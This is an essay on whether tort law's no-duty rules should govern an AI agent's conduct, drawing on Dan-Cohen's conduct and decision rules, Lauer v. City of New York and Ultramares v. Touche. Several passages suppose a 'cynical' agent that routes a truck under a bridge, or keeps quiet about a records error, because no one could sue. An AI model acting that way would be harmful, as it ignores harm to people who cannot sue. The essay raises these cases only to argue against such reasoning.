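# Whether the no-duty rules of tort law should limit an AI agent's own conduct

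## Negligence, no-duty rules and the two audiences of a legal rule

Tort law lets one private party sue another over a harm such as a broken leg or a botched operation. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, an introduction for law students, explains that these suits are civil rather than criminal. The claimant normally wants money, and most suits allege negligence, which is harm through carelessness. But courts do not award damages for every careless harm. In some types of case, judges reject all claims on the ground that the defendant owed the claimant "no duty". Their reasons often concern the courts themselves, for example that too many people would sue or that no judge could find a sensible place to limit liability. These rulings determine who gets compensated, but it is much less clear whether they also determine how anyone ought to behave. That question now arises for AI agents,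 which carry out tasks for a person or organisation (the agent's principal) and have to choose how to do them.

Suppose a haulage company uses an AI agent to plan routes. The short route for one tall load runs under a low bridge, and the agent estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the truck will hit the bridge and close it. A detour costs $500. A closed bridge would cost its owner $200,000 in repairs, and would cost the restaurants and shops on the far side $2 million in lost business because customers could no longer reach them. The bridge's owner could sue the company, but the restaurants almost certainly could not, however careless the routing. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) uses the stock example of the bridge and the restaurant to explain the American cases; the agent and the figures are hypothetical. Should the agent count the $2 million when it chooses a route?

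### What a negligence claimant has to show

A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care (duty), the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have (breach), that carelessness caused the harm (causation), and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate (damage). American judges decide whether there was a duty, but they leave breach to the jury whenever reasonable people could disagree about it.

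Questions about whole categories of defendant or loss go to the judge, and the standard justification is that judges decide many cases and can see patterns across them, while most jurors serve only a few times. CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter, describes duty as a gate-keeping mechanism for this reason. But in 1968 the California Supreme Court called duty a nineteenth-century device for curbing juries that judges feared would be too generous. Esper and Keating (2006), in *Abusing “Duty”*, quote that remark and complain that Californian judges have since returned to the device, in rulings that apply only to the case at hand. They argue that a duty ruling should cover a class of injurers and leave the particular facts to the jury.

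Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law, people by default owe a duty of reasonable care whenever their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Judges may withdraw that duty in exceptional classes of case, but they must state a reason of principle or policy for doing so (Geistfeld 2009, *Social Value as a Policy-Based Limitation of the Ordinary Duty*). Such a ruling is a no-duty rule. A whole class of negligence claims then fails because the defendant owed the claimant no duty of care, however careless the conduct. The judge can dismiss the claim on the pleadings, before hearing evidence about what the defendant did.

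A court can rule that a defendant owed no duty without finding that it acted carefully. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court considered an employer that had allegedly moved workers exposed to COVID-19 to a new building site, in breach of a county health order. Robert Kuciemba, who worked at the site, caught the virus, and his wife Corby caught it from him. Justice Corrigan found the harm to the household foreseeable and observed that a failure to take reasonable precautions is the essence of any negligence claim. Corby Kuciemba still lost, because the court thought that policy called for an exception covering all claims of this type. The ruling did not change the health order, which employers had to follow whether or not a worker's spouse could sue.

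Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to the claimant's own body or property, and there is no general duty to avoid causing it. Farnsworth, who as reporter was in effect the chief drafter of the Institute's restatement of the subject, says that such a duty needs a specific ground, such as the relationship between a lawyer and a client. The rule against recovery is well established where the loss results from damage to someone else's property, as with the restaurants and the bridge. The rule does not rest on the intuition that money matters less than bodily injury, which Farnsworth calls mostly nonsense, since a large financial loss can be far graver for its victim than a small injury. So the agent cannot infer from the rule that judges regard the restaurants' loss as trivial.

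For breach, the best-known test comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a federal appeal about a barge that broke loose from a Manhattan pier with no attendant aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of an attendant with the probability of a breakaway times the harm it would do. In general form, a precaution is required when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* its size. The formula does not specify whose losses to include in *L*, and in the routing case that choice changes the result. There, *B* is $500 and *P* is 0.001. If *L* includes only the bridge, the expected harm is $200 and the detour is a waste of money, but including the restaurants as well raises the expected harm to $2,200 and makes skipping the detour careless.

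### Conduct rules and decision rules

One way to approach that choice is to ask whom a no-duty rule is for. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham noticed that a ban on theft, addressed to everyone, and an instruction to hang thieves, addressed to judges, are two separate laws. He also thought that the instruction implied the ban, since anyone who learns that thieves are hanged learns not to steal. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, kept the distinction but rejected the implication. In this vocabulary, a conduct rule is addressed to people deciding how to act, and a decision rule (or adjudication rule) is addressed to courts and officials deciding cases.

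Earlier theorists had tried to explain law with only one kind of rule. Hans Kelsen treated all law as directives to officials. H.L.A. Hart objected that this erases the difference between a fine and a tax, because officials collect both, but only a fine is for something that people were not supposed to do. John Austin took the opposite view, that judges simply enforce the rules that bind the public. Dan-Cohen answers that a judge who sentences a thief needs a separate rule about sentencing, because the judge is not obeying the rule "do not steal". What the sentencing rule should contain is a question of policy that logic cannot settle. There is usually, but not always, good reason to make the two rules match.

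Tort scholars have a dispute that resembles the one about fines and taxes. *Tort Law for Cynics* (Priel, 2014) defends the view that a duty of care amounts to a requirement to pay damages if one breaches it, against "idealists" who think people must try to obey the duty. For a cynic, a no-duty rule would presumably remove liability for damages and leave open whether the conduct was all right.

To distinguish conduct rules from decision rules, Dan-Cohen imagined a society with "acoustic separation", in which the public sits in one soundproof room and hears only conduct rules, while officials sit in another and hear only decision rules. Lawmakers can send each group whatever message best serves the law's purposes without affecting the other. We can classify a real rule by asking whether its purposes would lead lawmakers in this society to send it to the public, to officials or to both. The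 rule's wording does not settle this, because a single statute can be both kinds of rule. In the real world each group overhears the other's messages, so decision rules have what Dan-Cohen calls side effects on conduct.

The criminal defence of duress, which excuses someone who commits a crime because another person has threatened them with serious harm, illustrates the test. If courts allow the defence, some people who could have resisted a threat will give in. If courts refuse it, they punish people for giving in to threats that the judges might have given in to themselves. The dilemma disappears if the public hears only the prohibition and officials are separately told not to punish, because courts can then show compassion without weakening deterrence. On this analysis, duress is only a decision rule, addressed to officials, and a member of the public who learns of it would be wrong to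 conclude that crime under threat is acceptable.

No society completely separates officials from the public, but Dan-Cohen thought that most separate them partly, because some legal messages reach officials much more reliably than they reach the public. Selective transmission is the sending of different messages to the two audiences by means of this partial separation, and it need not be planned. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Conduct Rules and Decision Rules* (2003) gives an example. A judge declares that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then acquits an ignorant defendant on the technical ground that the offence required a certain state of knowledge. Ordinary people take in the slogan, while lawyers take in the technicality. Dan-Cohen offered this account as an interpretation that might illuminate criminal law. He disclaimed any empirical proof and did not endorse the practice.

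Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replied that too much information about decision rules reaches the public. Courts publish their opinions, newspapers report them, and jurors have to learn the decision rules before they can apply them. Officials, lawyers and habitual criminals learn the rules fastest, so they benefit from the leniency while everyone else obeys the harsher version. Singer also disputed Dan-Cohen's argument that the strict conditions some courts put on a necessity defence for escaped prisoners show that groups who follow the law closely lose the benefit of decision rules. Singer thought those courts mainly feared that prisoners would invent threats, and noted that courts had refused the defence outright only fifteen years earlier and had been loosening it since. Singer also doubted that knowing the law changes what anyone does in an emergency.

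The historical points look strong, and the leakage objection is even stronger for no-duty rules and AI agents. No-duty rulings are public, so they can't be kept secret from an agent. A language model trained on case law has already seen them, and an agent, unlike a person with a knife at their throat, can look up the law in the middle of a task. But Singer's objection is mostly to concealment as a strategy, and the classification does not need concealment. One can ask whether a rule is addressed to the public or to the courts without trying to hide it from either. Someone who knows both kinds of rule can still tell them apart, as a judge does when she obeys the ban on theft in her own life and applies the rules for sentencing thieves in court.

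Dan-Cohen suspected that the distinction held generally but claimed it only for criminal law, so applying it to negligence is a further step. Legal Theory Lexicon, however, says that tort rules are usually assumed to have both audiences. A chapter on company law, *Evolving Directors' Duties in the Common Law World*, uses the same pair of terms for directors' duty of care, where American law combines demanding standards of conduct with lenient standards of review.

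The analogy with duress has a serious weakness, however. Duress is a defence to breaking a criminal prohibition that nobody doubts, so even if the defence is addressed only to officials, the public still has a rule to follow. In negligence, the duty of care is supposed to be the standard of conduct, so without it the public may have no rule at all. Esper and Keating accept something close to this. They argue that a no-duty ruling either hands the conduct over to another field of law, such as contract or property, or leaves it legally unregulated. An agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principal orders them (law-following AI) could easily take "unregulated" to mean "permitted". We therefore can't assume that every no-duty rule is addressed only to officials. Whether a particular rule is depends largely on why the court rejected the claim.

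### Four families of reasons

The *Restatement* lists five grounds for a no-duty ruling: conflict with social norms about responsibility, conflict with another domain of law, relational limitations, institutional competence and administrative difficulty, and deference to another branch of government. Someone deciding how to act needs a slightly different grouping that separates reasons about courts from reasons about the people involved.

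One group of reasons for no-duty rules concerns burdens on courts. The floodgates argument is that allowing one claim would bring more claims than courts could handle. In *Kuciemba* the court warned of a "deluge", a word Claims Journal quoted in its headline, *California Supreme Court, Warning of Litigation ‘Deluge,’ Rejects Take-Home COVID Claims* (2023). Another burden is difficulty of proof. The employer in *Kuciemba* argued that nobody could trace one infection among so many possible sources, from the commute to the grocery store. A third is the difficulty of drawing lines. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) rejected local businesses' claims partly because closeness to an industrial accident did not, by itself, give judges a workable boundary.

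A different worry is liability out of proportion to fault. Indeterminate liability is liability whose amount, duration and claimants nobody can know in advance. Farnsworth explains that it attaches to money losses in particular because of how they spread. A badly driven car usually hurts only those nearby, but a supplier who carelessly fails to deliver can foreseeably cause losses to the buyer, then the buyer's retailer, then the retailer's customers. A moment's inattention might bankrupt a firm, and other firms might give up useful activities in response. The employer's lawyer in *Kuciemba* told Claims Journal that the court had agreed a ruling for the wife would be devastating for employers.

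Courts may also find no duty in negligence because a contract or legislation takes priority. In Farnsworth's example, a house seller carelessly assures the buyer that the septic system works. The buyer has a claim in contract but misses the contract's short deadline for complaints. The court refuses a negligence claim on the same facts because allowing one would make the deadline pointless. Judges also refrain from imposing a duty where a legislature or public agency has already decided the matter.

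Last, a court may reject a claim because the defendant did not wrong the claimant. A restaurant that wins its neighbour's customers with better food causes the neighbour a real loss but does not wrong it. A harder example is a claimant whom no reasonable person could have seen to be at risk.

Scholars disagree about which of these a court may properly use. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, leading tort theorists whom Geistfeld discusses, accept refusals based on deference to other bodies of law or on the difficulty of adjudicating. They reject other policy-driven refusals because they hold that negligence law exists to give a remedy for every legally wrongful injury. On that view, a claim that fails because courts could not manage it still concerns a wrong. Geistfeld thinks that social values can also shape what one person owes another, without any adding up of costs and benefits. If he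 is right, the word "policy" in an opinion may refer to either a limit on remedies or a limit on the obligation itself. The court's wording sometimes helps to show which is meant. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), a suit against gun makers, New York's highest court wrote of the need to "limit the legal consequences of wrongs to a controllable degree", which assumes that there are wrongs whose consequences need limiting.

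### The sorting question

One test for the harder cases, adapted from Dan-Cohen's rooms, is whether the reason the court gave would still count for someone deciding what to do if no court could ever hear a claim. Judges do not use this test, and Dan-Cohen did not propose it for tort. Applying it to AI agents is an inference from work about human defendants.

The floodgates argument fails the test, because where nobody can sue there is no flood of lawsuits to prevent, and the restaurants' $2 million loss is the same. Difficulty of proof mostly fails as well. An agent that is unsure whether its action will hurt anyone should put a lower *P* into Hand's formula, but that uncertainty about future harm is different from a court's difficulty in tracing a past infection. The absence of a wrong passes, because the better restaurant may stay in business even if there are no courts.

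Contract and disproportion need more care. If the people who will bear a loss have agreed to bear it, perhaps for a lower price, their bargain is a reason for the agent with or without courts. But the restaurants made no bargain with the haulage company. They may have bought insurance against interruptions, but insurance only spreads the loss. As for disproportion, no one faces crushing damages in a world without awards. Caution can still mean giving up something valuable, but Hand's *B* already includes that cost, and here *B* is a $500 detour.

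Farnsworth also reports an argument that would pass the test, although courts have not relied on it. Economists point out that diners who cannot cross the bridge will mostly eat somewhere else, so one owner's loss is another's gain. An agent that cared only about total losses would then count only losses not offset by someone else's gain. On the figures above, the detour would still be worth its cost if more than 15 per cent of the $2 million were not offset. The usual objection is that tort courts also care about unjust transfers of wealth, and an agent could have the same reason to care who loses.

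A reason that fails the test doesn't justify the agent in ignoring the harm. That failure alone doesn't oblige the agent to prevent the harm; the obligation has to come from another source, such as a comparison like Hand's, a regulation, or the principal's own standards.

Many opinions will contain reasons of both sorts. In *Kuciemba*, the feared deluge of lawsuits drops out at once, because it depends on there being courts. Corrigan's distinction of timing also fits the test rather well: the court judged foreseeability by what employers could have known when they acted, but judged policy by the burdens a duty would place on future defendants. Yet the opinion also says that a duty may give way where an activity is so useful, and avoiding the injuries so burdensome to society, that these outweigh the good liability would do. Even without courts, a building firm in 2020 could have treated the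 usefulness of its work as a reason to keep building, though it would have been a poor reason to send exposed workers to a new site.

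## What a court means by "no duty": Lauer v. City of New York

Three-year-old Andrew Lauer died in Queens, New York, on August 7, 1993. Eddy Lilavois, a city medical examiner, performed an autopsy that afternoon, found heavy bleeding in the lower brain and upper spine, and ruled the death a homicide caused by blunt injuries. The police questioned Andrew's father, Edward, for 12 hours, and at the funeral officers told mourners that he had killed his son. On August 31, Lilavois and a neuropathologist examined the brain more closely and found that a ruptured aneurysm had killed the boy. Their report went into the medical examiner's files in October. Lilavois did not correct the autopsy report or the death certificate, and nobody told the police, the district attorney or the father.

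The investigation went on for another 17 months, until the New York *Daily News* enquired and learned that the medical examiner's office had long ago reclassified the death as natural. By then Lauer's wife had fled from him and sued for divorce, and he had sold the family home and left a neighbourhood that treated him as a pariah. Weeks before the story, a police captain had written to Lauer's wife that there was enough evidence to arrest him. Lauer sued the city for $10 million. The lower courts dismissed most of his claims, but one reached the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals. Lauer argued that the medical examiner had caused him severe emotional distress by carelessly leaving the record uncorrected. In *Lauer v. City of New York* (2000), the majority rejected that claim too, because the medical examiner's office had owed him no duty.

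### What the examiner still had to do

Nobody in the case defended the examiner's silence. New York law on suits against cities distinguishes discretionary acts, which call for judgement, from ministerial acts, where a rule dictates the result. A city is immune from liability for careless discretionary acts, and this immunity covered the mistaken autopsy. Passing on the corrected finding took no judgement, because section 557(g) of the New York City Charter required the chief medical examiner to "promptly deliver" to the district attorney all records on any death that showed an indication of criminality. The majority accepted that the failure to do so was ministerial and called it misconduct. Judge Smith, dissenting, described the breach of the Charter as undisputed.

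The majority held that overcoming the city's immunity did not by itself give Lauer a claim. He also had to show that the city owed a duty directly to him, and without one it would owe no damages "however careless the conduct or foreseeable the harm". The majority said that courts usually define duty "as a matter of policy" and must consider how each ruling will affect later cases. It also wanted to keep the legal consequences of wrongs to a controllable degree, a phrase the same court used again a year later in the gun makers' case. It thought extra caution was right when public money would pay the damages. Lauer relied on the Charter, but in New York breaking a statute supports a tort claim only if the statute was meant to protect individuals from the kind of harm in question, and the majority found no duty to Lauer in the Charter.

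None of these reasons would have helped Lilavois decide whether to send the report. If no court could hear a claim, there would be no awards to pay from public funds and no precedents to limit, but an innocent man would still be the chief suspect in a killing that never happened. The Charter would still require the examiner to hand over the records, and a medical examiner who kept quiet the next time because of the ruling would be breaking the law.

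In *Lauer v. City of New York*, the intermediate appeal court ruled for Lauer before the Court of Appeals reversed it. The intermediate court explained that when judges express a government's immunity in terms of duty, they say that an official owes reasonable performance to the general public but not to any particular member of it. On this account, the official still has a duty, but no individual can enforce it. New York has kept the rule. In *Valdez v City of New York*, the Court of Appeals justified it on the ground that the government does not insure citizens against harm by third parties. In *Maldovan v County of Erie*, Judge Troutman (2022) refused to widen the exceptions for a woman whose mother and brother had abused and murdered her at home, despite alleged failures by social services, citing the cost to municipalities as one reason.

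In those later cases, officials failed to protect someone from a danger that other people had created. Smith's best point was that Lilavois had created this danger himself. His finding had started the investigation, he allegedly knew the father was a suspect, and only he and his office had the evidence to clear the father. Smith thought the risk therefore fell on a very small group of people, and that removing it would have taken minimal effort. The court had already been willing to hold New York's transit authority liable for employees who watched from safety and did not call for help while attackers beat a passenger to death.

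Smith also answered the worry that plaintiffs would invent distress. New York courts normally asked for physical symptoms, but they had made exceptions where the circumstances made serious distress likely. One court had let a father sue after a coroner mistook the remains of the family's pet rabbit for his child's. Smith thought seventeen months as a murder suspect was enough to show that Lauer's distress was real. The judges disagreed about whether Lauer could sue, but not about whether the examiner should have sent the report.

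### Four meanings of "duty"

Goldberg and Zipursky's *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001) uses *Lauer* as its main example of how much can depend on the meaning of "duty". They found four uses of the word in judicial opinions, which Rabin's *The Duty Concept in Negligence Law* (2001) sets out and then criticises.

What they call the primary sense is an obligation to be vigilant of the type of harm that the claimant suffered. In *Lauer* this would mean asking whether an examiner who has wrongly reported a homicide must take care not to leave an innocent parent under suspicion. The answer would tell an examiner how to behave, before any harm had happened and whether or not anybody later sued. (On one theory it would also settle which risks count in the standard of care.)

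A court may instead mean that the defendant breached a duty, but not one owed to this claimant. Goldberg and Zipursky call this the nexus between breach and duty. It treats duty as relational, meaning that one person always owes care to another. Part of the majority opinion in *Lauer* reads this way. The court required Lauer to identify a defendant who owed "not a general duty to society, but a specific duty to him". This requirement makes sense only if someone can owe the general duty without owing the specific one, so Lauer's failure to meet it does not show that the examiner was free to do as he liked.

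Sometimes "no duty" means only that no reasonable jury could find the defendant careless on the evidence. Rabin agrees that this usage is a muddle, and uses baseball fans hit by stray balls to show why it matters. A judge might reject a fan's claim because the club had put up enough netting for its particular seats. Rabin thinks the courts are doing something broader. They would protect the open-air character of the game for every club, even if injuries cost more each year than screens would. A ruling that one club put up enough netting is a judgment about conduct, but it applies an existing standard of care, and a club with more dangerous seats could not rely on it.

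In its last use, "no duty" means an exemption from liability. The court refuses liability because of the wider consequences of letting such claimants recover, and leaves open whether the defendant ought to have taken care. The majority's remarks about controllable liability and public funds fit this use.

Only the obligation sense of "duty" tells people directly what they must watch out for. If the Court of Appeals had denied a duty in that sense, it would have told medical examiners that they need not consider wrongly suspected parents at all, and nothing in its reasons amounts to that. Goldberg and Zipursky thought the father's claim might well have gone ahead if the court had asked what the examiner was obliged to do.

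### A presumption with exceptions

Goldberg and Zipursky were attacking a 1999 draft of the *Restatement (Third)*. Under the draft, a defendant whose negligence had caused the harm would still escape liability if the court found no duty. The draft explained such findings by special problems of principle or policy that justified withholding liability. On this wording, the defendant has already been careless before the question of duty arises, so "no duty" can only be an exemption. Goldberg and Zipursky complained that duty had become a label for whether the court had made a policy exception, when its proper function was to define what people must take care about.

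The final version, which the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, is more balanced, because section 7 starts from the ordinary duty of care and then allows exceptions. But the wording of the exceptions is still ambiguous. *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, an article on a law firm's website, reproduces the wording, under which a court may remove or modify the duty when "an articulated countervailing principle or policy warrants denying or limiting liability". Because this lets a court base a conclusion about duty on a reason about liability, a court that follows it faithfully could still leave readers unsure whether the defendant had no obligation or simply would not have to pay.

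The Institute made one helpful change. The *Restatement* takes foreseeability out of the decision about duty, as Steenson (2023) explains in the *Mississippi Law Journal*. A judge who follows it therefore can't use "no duty" to mean that the harm was unforeseeable, because foreseeability is now considered elsewhere in the case. Smith's dissent used the older approach and based the duty largely on the foreseeable danger to Lauer.

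Esper and Keating think that where negligence law clearly governs, the only recurring use of "no duty" should be to identify risks too remote for a reasonable person to consider guarding against. They would have judges use proximate cause, the doctrine that cuts off responsibility for distant consequences, to limit how far liability extends. If courts adopted this proposal, a no-duty ruling would usually be good evidence about how to behave. New York is far from adopting it, since the majority in *Lauer* denied a duty while treating foreseeability as irrelevant.

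The presumption in section 7 also covers only physical harm, so Lauer's distress falls outside it.

Rabin agreed with much of the criticism of the draft, particularly that it ignored occasions when courts had used duty to expand liability. But he did not believe that the wrong definition of duty had cost Lauer his case. He argued that the majority understood that the father had suffered, but gave his suffering less weight, compared with the worry about a flood of claims, than the dissent did. He also objected more generally that judges weigh both kinds of concern together under the heading of duty, so a separate category for policy exemptions does not match how they think. When New York's courts held that the police owed no duty to a woman who had asked for protection from threats, they were worried partly about the number of claims and partly about judges second-guessing the police.

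*Lauer* supports Rabin's view. Within a few paragraphs, the majority relied on the lack of a link to this claimant, the need to control liability and the cost to the public, and it never said which of these decided the case. Placing the whole ruling under one of the four headings would mean ignoring part of the opinion.

But a person deciding how to act can consider a court's reasons one at a time, even if the judge added them together. Two of Rabin's other examples show how. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist whose patient threatens to harm an identifiable person must warn the potential victim. Rabin lists confidentiality among the concerns against imposing this duty. It would matter to a therapist even if there were no courts, because patients who expect exposure will say less. New York's courts refuse to hear claims that parents supervised a young child carelessly,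 for instance by leaving a toddler near scalding bathwater. They do not want to second-guess families whose religious and ethnic traditions differ on how to raise children. The courts' reluctance to interfere does not give a parent a reason to leave a toddler in that danger, but respect for different traditions may still give parents some freedom over how much independence to allow.

Rabin's objection does expose a limit to this method. If a judge rejects a claim for three reasons and only one concerns courts, nobody can tell from the result whether the other two would have been enough. Someone deciding how to act then has to weigh those two again, and the fact that the claimant lost is little help.

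### Obligations or prices

Goldberg and Zipursky assume that a duty of care, in its primary sense, is something people really have to obey. Tort scholars in Britain have argued about whether that is true. In 2004 Nicholas McBride called those who think it is true idealists, and those who see a duty of care as only a requirement to pay damages cynics. He sided with the idealists and held that each of us has "millions" of such duties. In *Many Duties of Care* (2006), David Howarth agreed that the cynics were wrong, but thought there was only one duty, not to harm others by faulty conduct.

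Whether tort law has one general duty or many separate ones probably affects who wins, though Priel acknowledges that the question sounds arcane. When a new type of case comes along, judges who start from one general duty will look for reasons to make an exception, while those who start from many separate duties will want a close analogy before recognising another. Fewer claimants are likely to succeed under the second approach.

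In defending the cynic, Priel points out that most idealists, including McBride, Goldberg and Zipursky, already let policy limit which duties exist. The two sides still disagree about what follows once a court has recognised a duty. Idealists say that people must try not to breach their duties. But they also insist that these duties are legal rather than moral, so Priel argues that they can't rely on the moral idea that one should never do wrong. A legal duty might let people choose between taking care and paying damages. Judges have described duties in both ways, so Priel proposes looking at what the law does.

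McBride's evidence included punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish. On his view, they make sense only if the defendant has broken a real obligation. Priel answers that economists explain them as a way to deter. Some victims never sue, so ordinary damages deter too little and courts need to add to them. He also notes that punitive awards are far more common in the United States, where the economic view of tort is strong, than in England. Many American states take a substantial share of the award, in some cases 75 per cent, which is odd if the award is about a wrong between two people.

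McBride also cited injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Such an order is harder to describe as a price. But Priel observes that McBride again had to rely on American law because there were no English cases to cite. On punitive damages, at least, Priel has the stronger argument. This doesn't prove that duties are only prices, since a legal system could impose real obligations and still enforce them with money.

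Priel's most controversial claim, about what the law should be, is that it is sometimes better for a tort to happen and the victim to receive compensation than for the tort not to happen, because avoiding torts has costs.

None of these scholars was writing about AI agents, but their views lead to different behaviour in an agent whose principal has told it to obey its tort duties. Suppose the haulage company's truck now has a one in 200 chance of hitting the bridge. The expected repair bill is $1,000 and the detour still costs $500, so Hand's formula requires the detour even if we count only the bridge. An idealist agent takes it. A cynical agent compares the cost of the detour with the damages it expects the company to pay. If the bridge's owner is sure to sue and win, the expected damages are also $1,000, and the agent takes the detour too. But if a claim has only a one-in-four chance of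 being brought and succeeding, the expected damages fall to $250 and the agent sends the truck under the bridge. Quadrupling the damages would make the agent take the detour again, which illustrates the economists' case for punitive damages. No multiplier would make the agent count the restaurants' losses, because the restaurants have no claim.

So a cynical agent gives weak protection to people who seldom sue and none to people who can't. But it has no reason to read a no-duty ruling as permission, since it takes the ruling to mean only that it won't have to pay damages.

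An idealist agent treats duties as real obligations, so it is more likely to misread the ruling of "no duty" as meaning that it has no obligation. To avoid this mistake, it must check whether the court denied that anyone had to take care or only that this claimant could recover. Howarth's single duty is a safer starting point, because the agent already has a general obligation not to harm people by faulty conduct and needs a reason to set it aside. The burden on courts would not be a good enough reason.

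Suppose an AI agent keeps the records of a medical examiner's office and discovers a mistake like Lilavois's. A cynical agent would see that after *Lauer* the office can stay silent without owing the father anything. An idealist agent might reach the right answer if it read the opinion closely. But the clearest instruction to send the report is in the City Charter, which is not part of tort law, so an agent told to obey only its tort duties would have no reason to look there.

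## Careless auditors and unknown lenders: Ultramares v. Touche

A city charter required the medical examiner in *Lauer* to hand over his findings, whether or not the father could sue. Accountants who audit a company check its financial statements against its records, and their contract with the company requires them to take care. But the people who lose most from a careless audit are often lenders who had no part in that contract. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) held for New York's highest court that such a lender could not sue the accountants for negligence.

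Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber and needed a great deal of credit. In January 1924 it hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet for the end of 1923. The certified sheet showed assets of $2,550,671.88 and liabilities of $1,479,956.62, for a net worth of $1,070,715.26, but the company was insolvent. The accountants knew that Stern would show the sheet to banks and other creditors, and they supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them who would read it or how much those readers might lend.

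When the audit began, no one had updated Stern's general ledger since the previous April, so a junior accountant named Siess did it, finishing on Sunday, February 3. He put December's accounts receivable, the money that customers owed, at $644,758.17. At some point that day, a Stern employee named Romberg wrote another $706,843.07 underneath, for sales that had never happened. Siess saw the new figure and included it, assuming that someone would verify it later, but no one did. The false entry made up about two thirds of the certified net worth. Seventeen invoices supposedly supported it, but they had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers, and Cardozo thought a glance would have revealed a problem. The accountants said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but did not claim that any of the seventeen were among them. They had also learned that Stern had pledged the same accounts to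 as many as four banks at once, and had accepted Romberg's explanation.

Ultramares was a factor, a firm that finances other firms' trade. It refused to lend to Stern without a certified balance sheet, and Stern gave it one of the 32 copies. Its last three loans, in December 1924, came to $165,000, and Stern was bankrupt by January 2. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for negligence. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and an intermediate court restored it. The Court of Appeals threw it out again because the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care.

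### Why the lender lost

Cardozo accepted that the jury could reasonably find the audit negligent, but he objected to what would follow if lenders could sue over it. One careless slip might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", since Stern could use the certificate in any deal it liked. Lawyers who vouched for municipal bonds would become liable to every investor if they overlooked a statute. Negligence would also reach almost as far as fraud, so the many cases that claimants had lost because they could prove only carelessness would no longer make sense. He thought so large a change should be left to the legislature.

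He also had to explain why the case differed from *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which he had ruled nine years earlier for a buyer of beans against weighers hired by the seller (Cardozo, 1922). The seller asked the weighers to weigh 905 bags and send the buyer a copy of the certificate. The buyer paid by the certified weight, discovered on resale that the beans were 11,854 pounds short, and sued for the $1,261.26 it had overpaid. The weighers owed the buyer care because its reliance was "the end and aim of the transaction". Stern's certificate, by contrast, was mainly for use in Stern's own business, and lenders used it only incidentally.

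Victor Goldberg (2002), in *A Reexamination of Glanzer v. Shepard*, explains the contrast by saying that accountants could not be expected to consider the problems of such an ill-defined group as they worked. If that were the reason, the ruling would be guidance about conduct. But Touche's accountants didn't need the lenders' names to see the danger, because an invented $706,843.07 would mislead any lender in much the same way. The court even treated them as having had notice that creditors would see the certificate, and for that reason held them to a duty of honesty towards those creditors. The accountants could not foresee how much they might owe, whereas the weighers faced a claim from one buyer for the price of the missing beans.

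A large class of potential victims gives judges a reason to limit liability and accountants a reason to take care. Shampaine's *Liability of Accountants to Third Parties for Negligence and Deceit*, a law-review note on the decision, argued that the size of the class favoured a duty because it showed how widespread the danger was. As an argument for liability this is open to dispute, because the awards might still be ruinous, but it is hard to answer as a reason to open seventeen invoices. If no court could hear a claim, the accountants would have no awards to fear, yet the false balance sheet would mislead just as many people. The overlap with fraud and the deference to the legislature also have no bearing on how carefully the accountants should work.

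One of Cardozo's remarks would matter even if no court were involved. He doubted that an ordinary businessman who received a certificate for free, as one of many possible investors, would expect more than honesty. If lenders did expect so little, accountants would have some reason to do less for them. But Ultramares had made a certified balance sheet a condition of lending, which suggests it cared whether someone had checked the figures.

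### What the accountants still had to do

The accountants still owed Stern's company both honesty and professional care. They owed lenders honesty, and Cardozo interpreted that duty strictly, counting it as fraud to claim knowledge one did not have. The certificate stated as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. If that was false, the accountants could be liable for deceit even if they had believed it. The certificate also gave their opinion that the balance sheet presented a true view of the company, and an expert's opinion could be fraudulent if its grounds were too weak for anyone to have genuinely believed it. The trial judge had dismissed Ultramares's fraud claim, but Cardozo's court sent it back for a new trial.

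The law professor Leon Green, whom Shampaine quotes, concluded that the decision had increased accountants' responsibility, because someone who certifies facts without qualification has to be correct, not merely diligent. Shampaine was less sure, because some accountants are careless without being fraudulent, and lenders have no remedy against them.

Even so, the accountants already had to make the check that would have saved Ultramares, because they owed it to their client. They were producing a single balance sheet, and could not audit it carefully for the company and carelessly for its lenders. An accountant who read the decision and stopped verifying unsupported entries because lenders could no longer sue for negligence would be breaking the contract with the client. That accountant would also risk a fraud claim from the lenders by certifying that the entries matched the books. The court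 limited who could sue for negligence but did not change the work required of accountants. In that respect the ruling worked like the exemptions that Goldberg and Zipursky describe, although Cardozo put it as a denial that the accountants owed the lender any duty of care.

This lets an agent deal quickly with many no-duty rules. If it already owes somebody a precaution that also protects people who can't sue, it needn't work out what it owes those people. The same often holds for lost income after accidents, since a driver who avoids hitting a bridge also protects the restaurants beyond it. But in the original routing example, care for the bridge's owner did not require the detour, so the agent still had to decide what it owed the restaurants.

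### When the client wants less

Cardozo observed that accountants with a duty to the public would "at times" face a stricter standard than they owed their employer. An omission that was reasonable for an accountant working for a presumably honest business might be unreasonable for one who had "to be suspicious even of one's principal". He offered this as a reason against the duty, but it also means that an auditor who takes reasonable care for the client will not always take enough to protect the lender.

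Stern is an extreme case. The company that paid for the audit was in substance Stern himself, and the people running it had falsified the books. If Hand's formula counted only the company's losses, the auditors would have had little reason to look at the invoices, since the invented sales helped the company borrow. The bean seller, which paid for the weighing, also gained from the mistake, receiving $1,261.26 too much.

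The standard of care stayed high because neither the weighing nor the audit was worth buying unless an outsider could trust it. Goldberg found testimony in the trial record that merchants had a general agreement that a disinterested party should do their weighing. The accountants' contract likewise called for the care of their profession, and a client's indifference does not lower that standard, even if Stern privately hoped the accountants would miss something.

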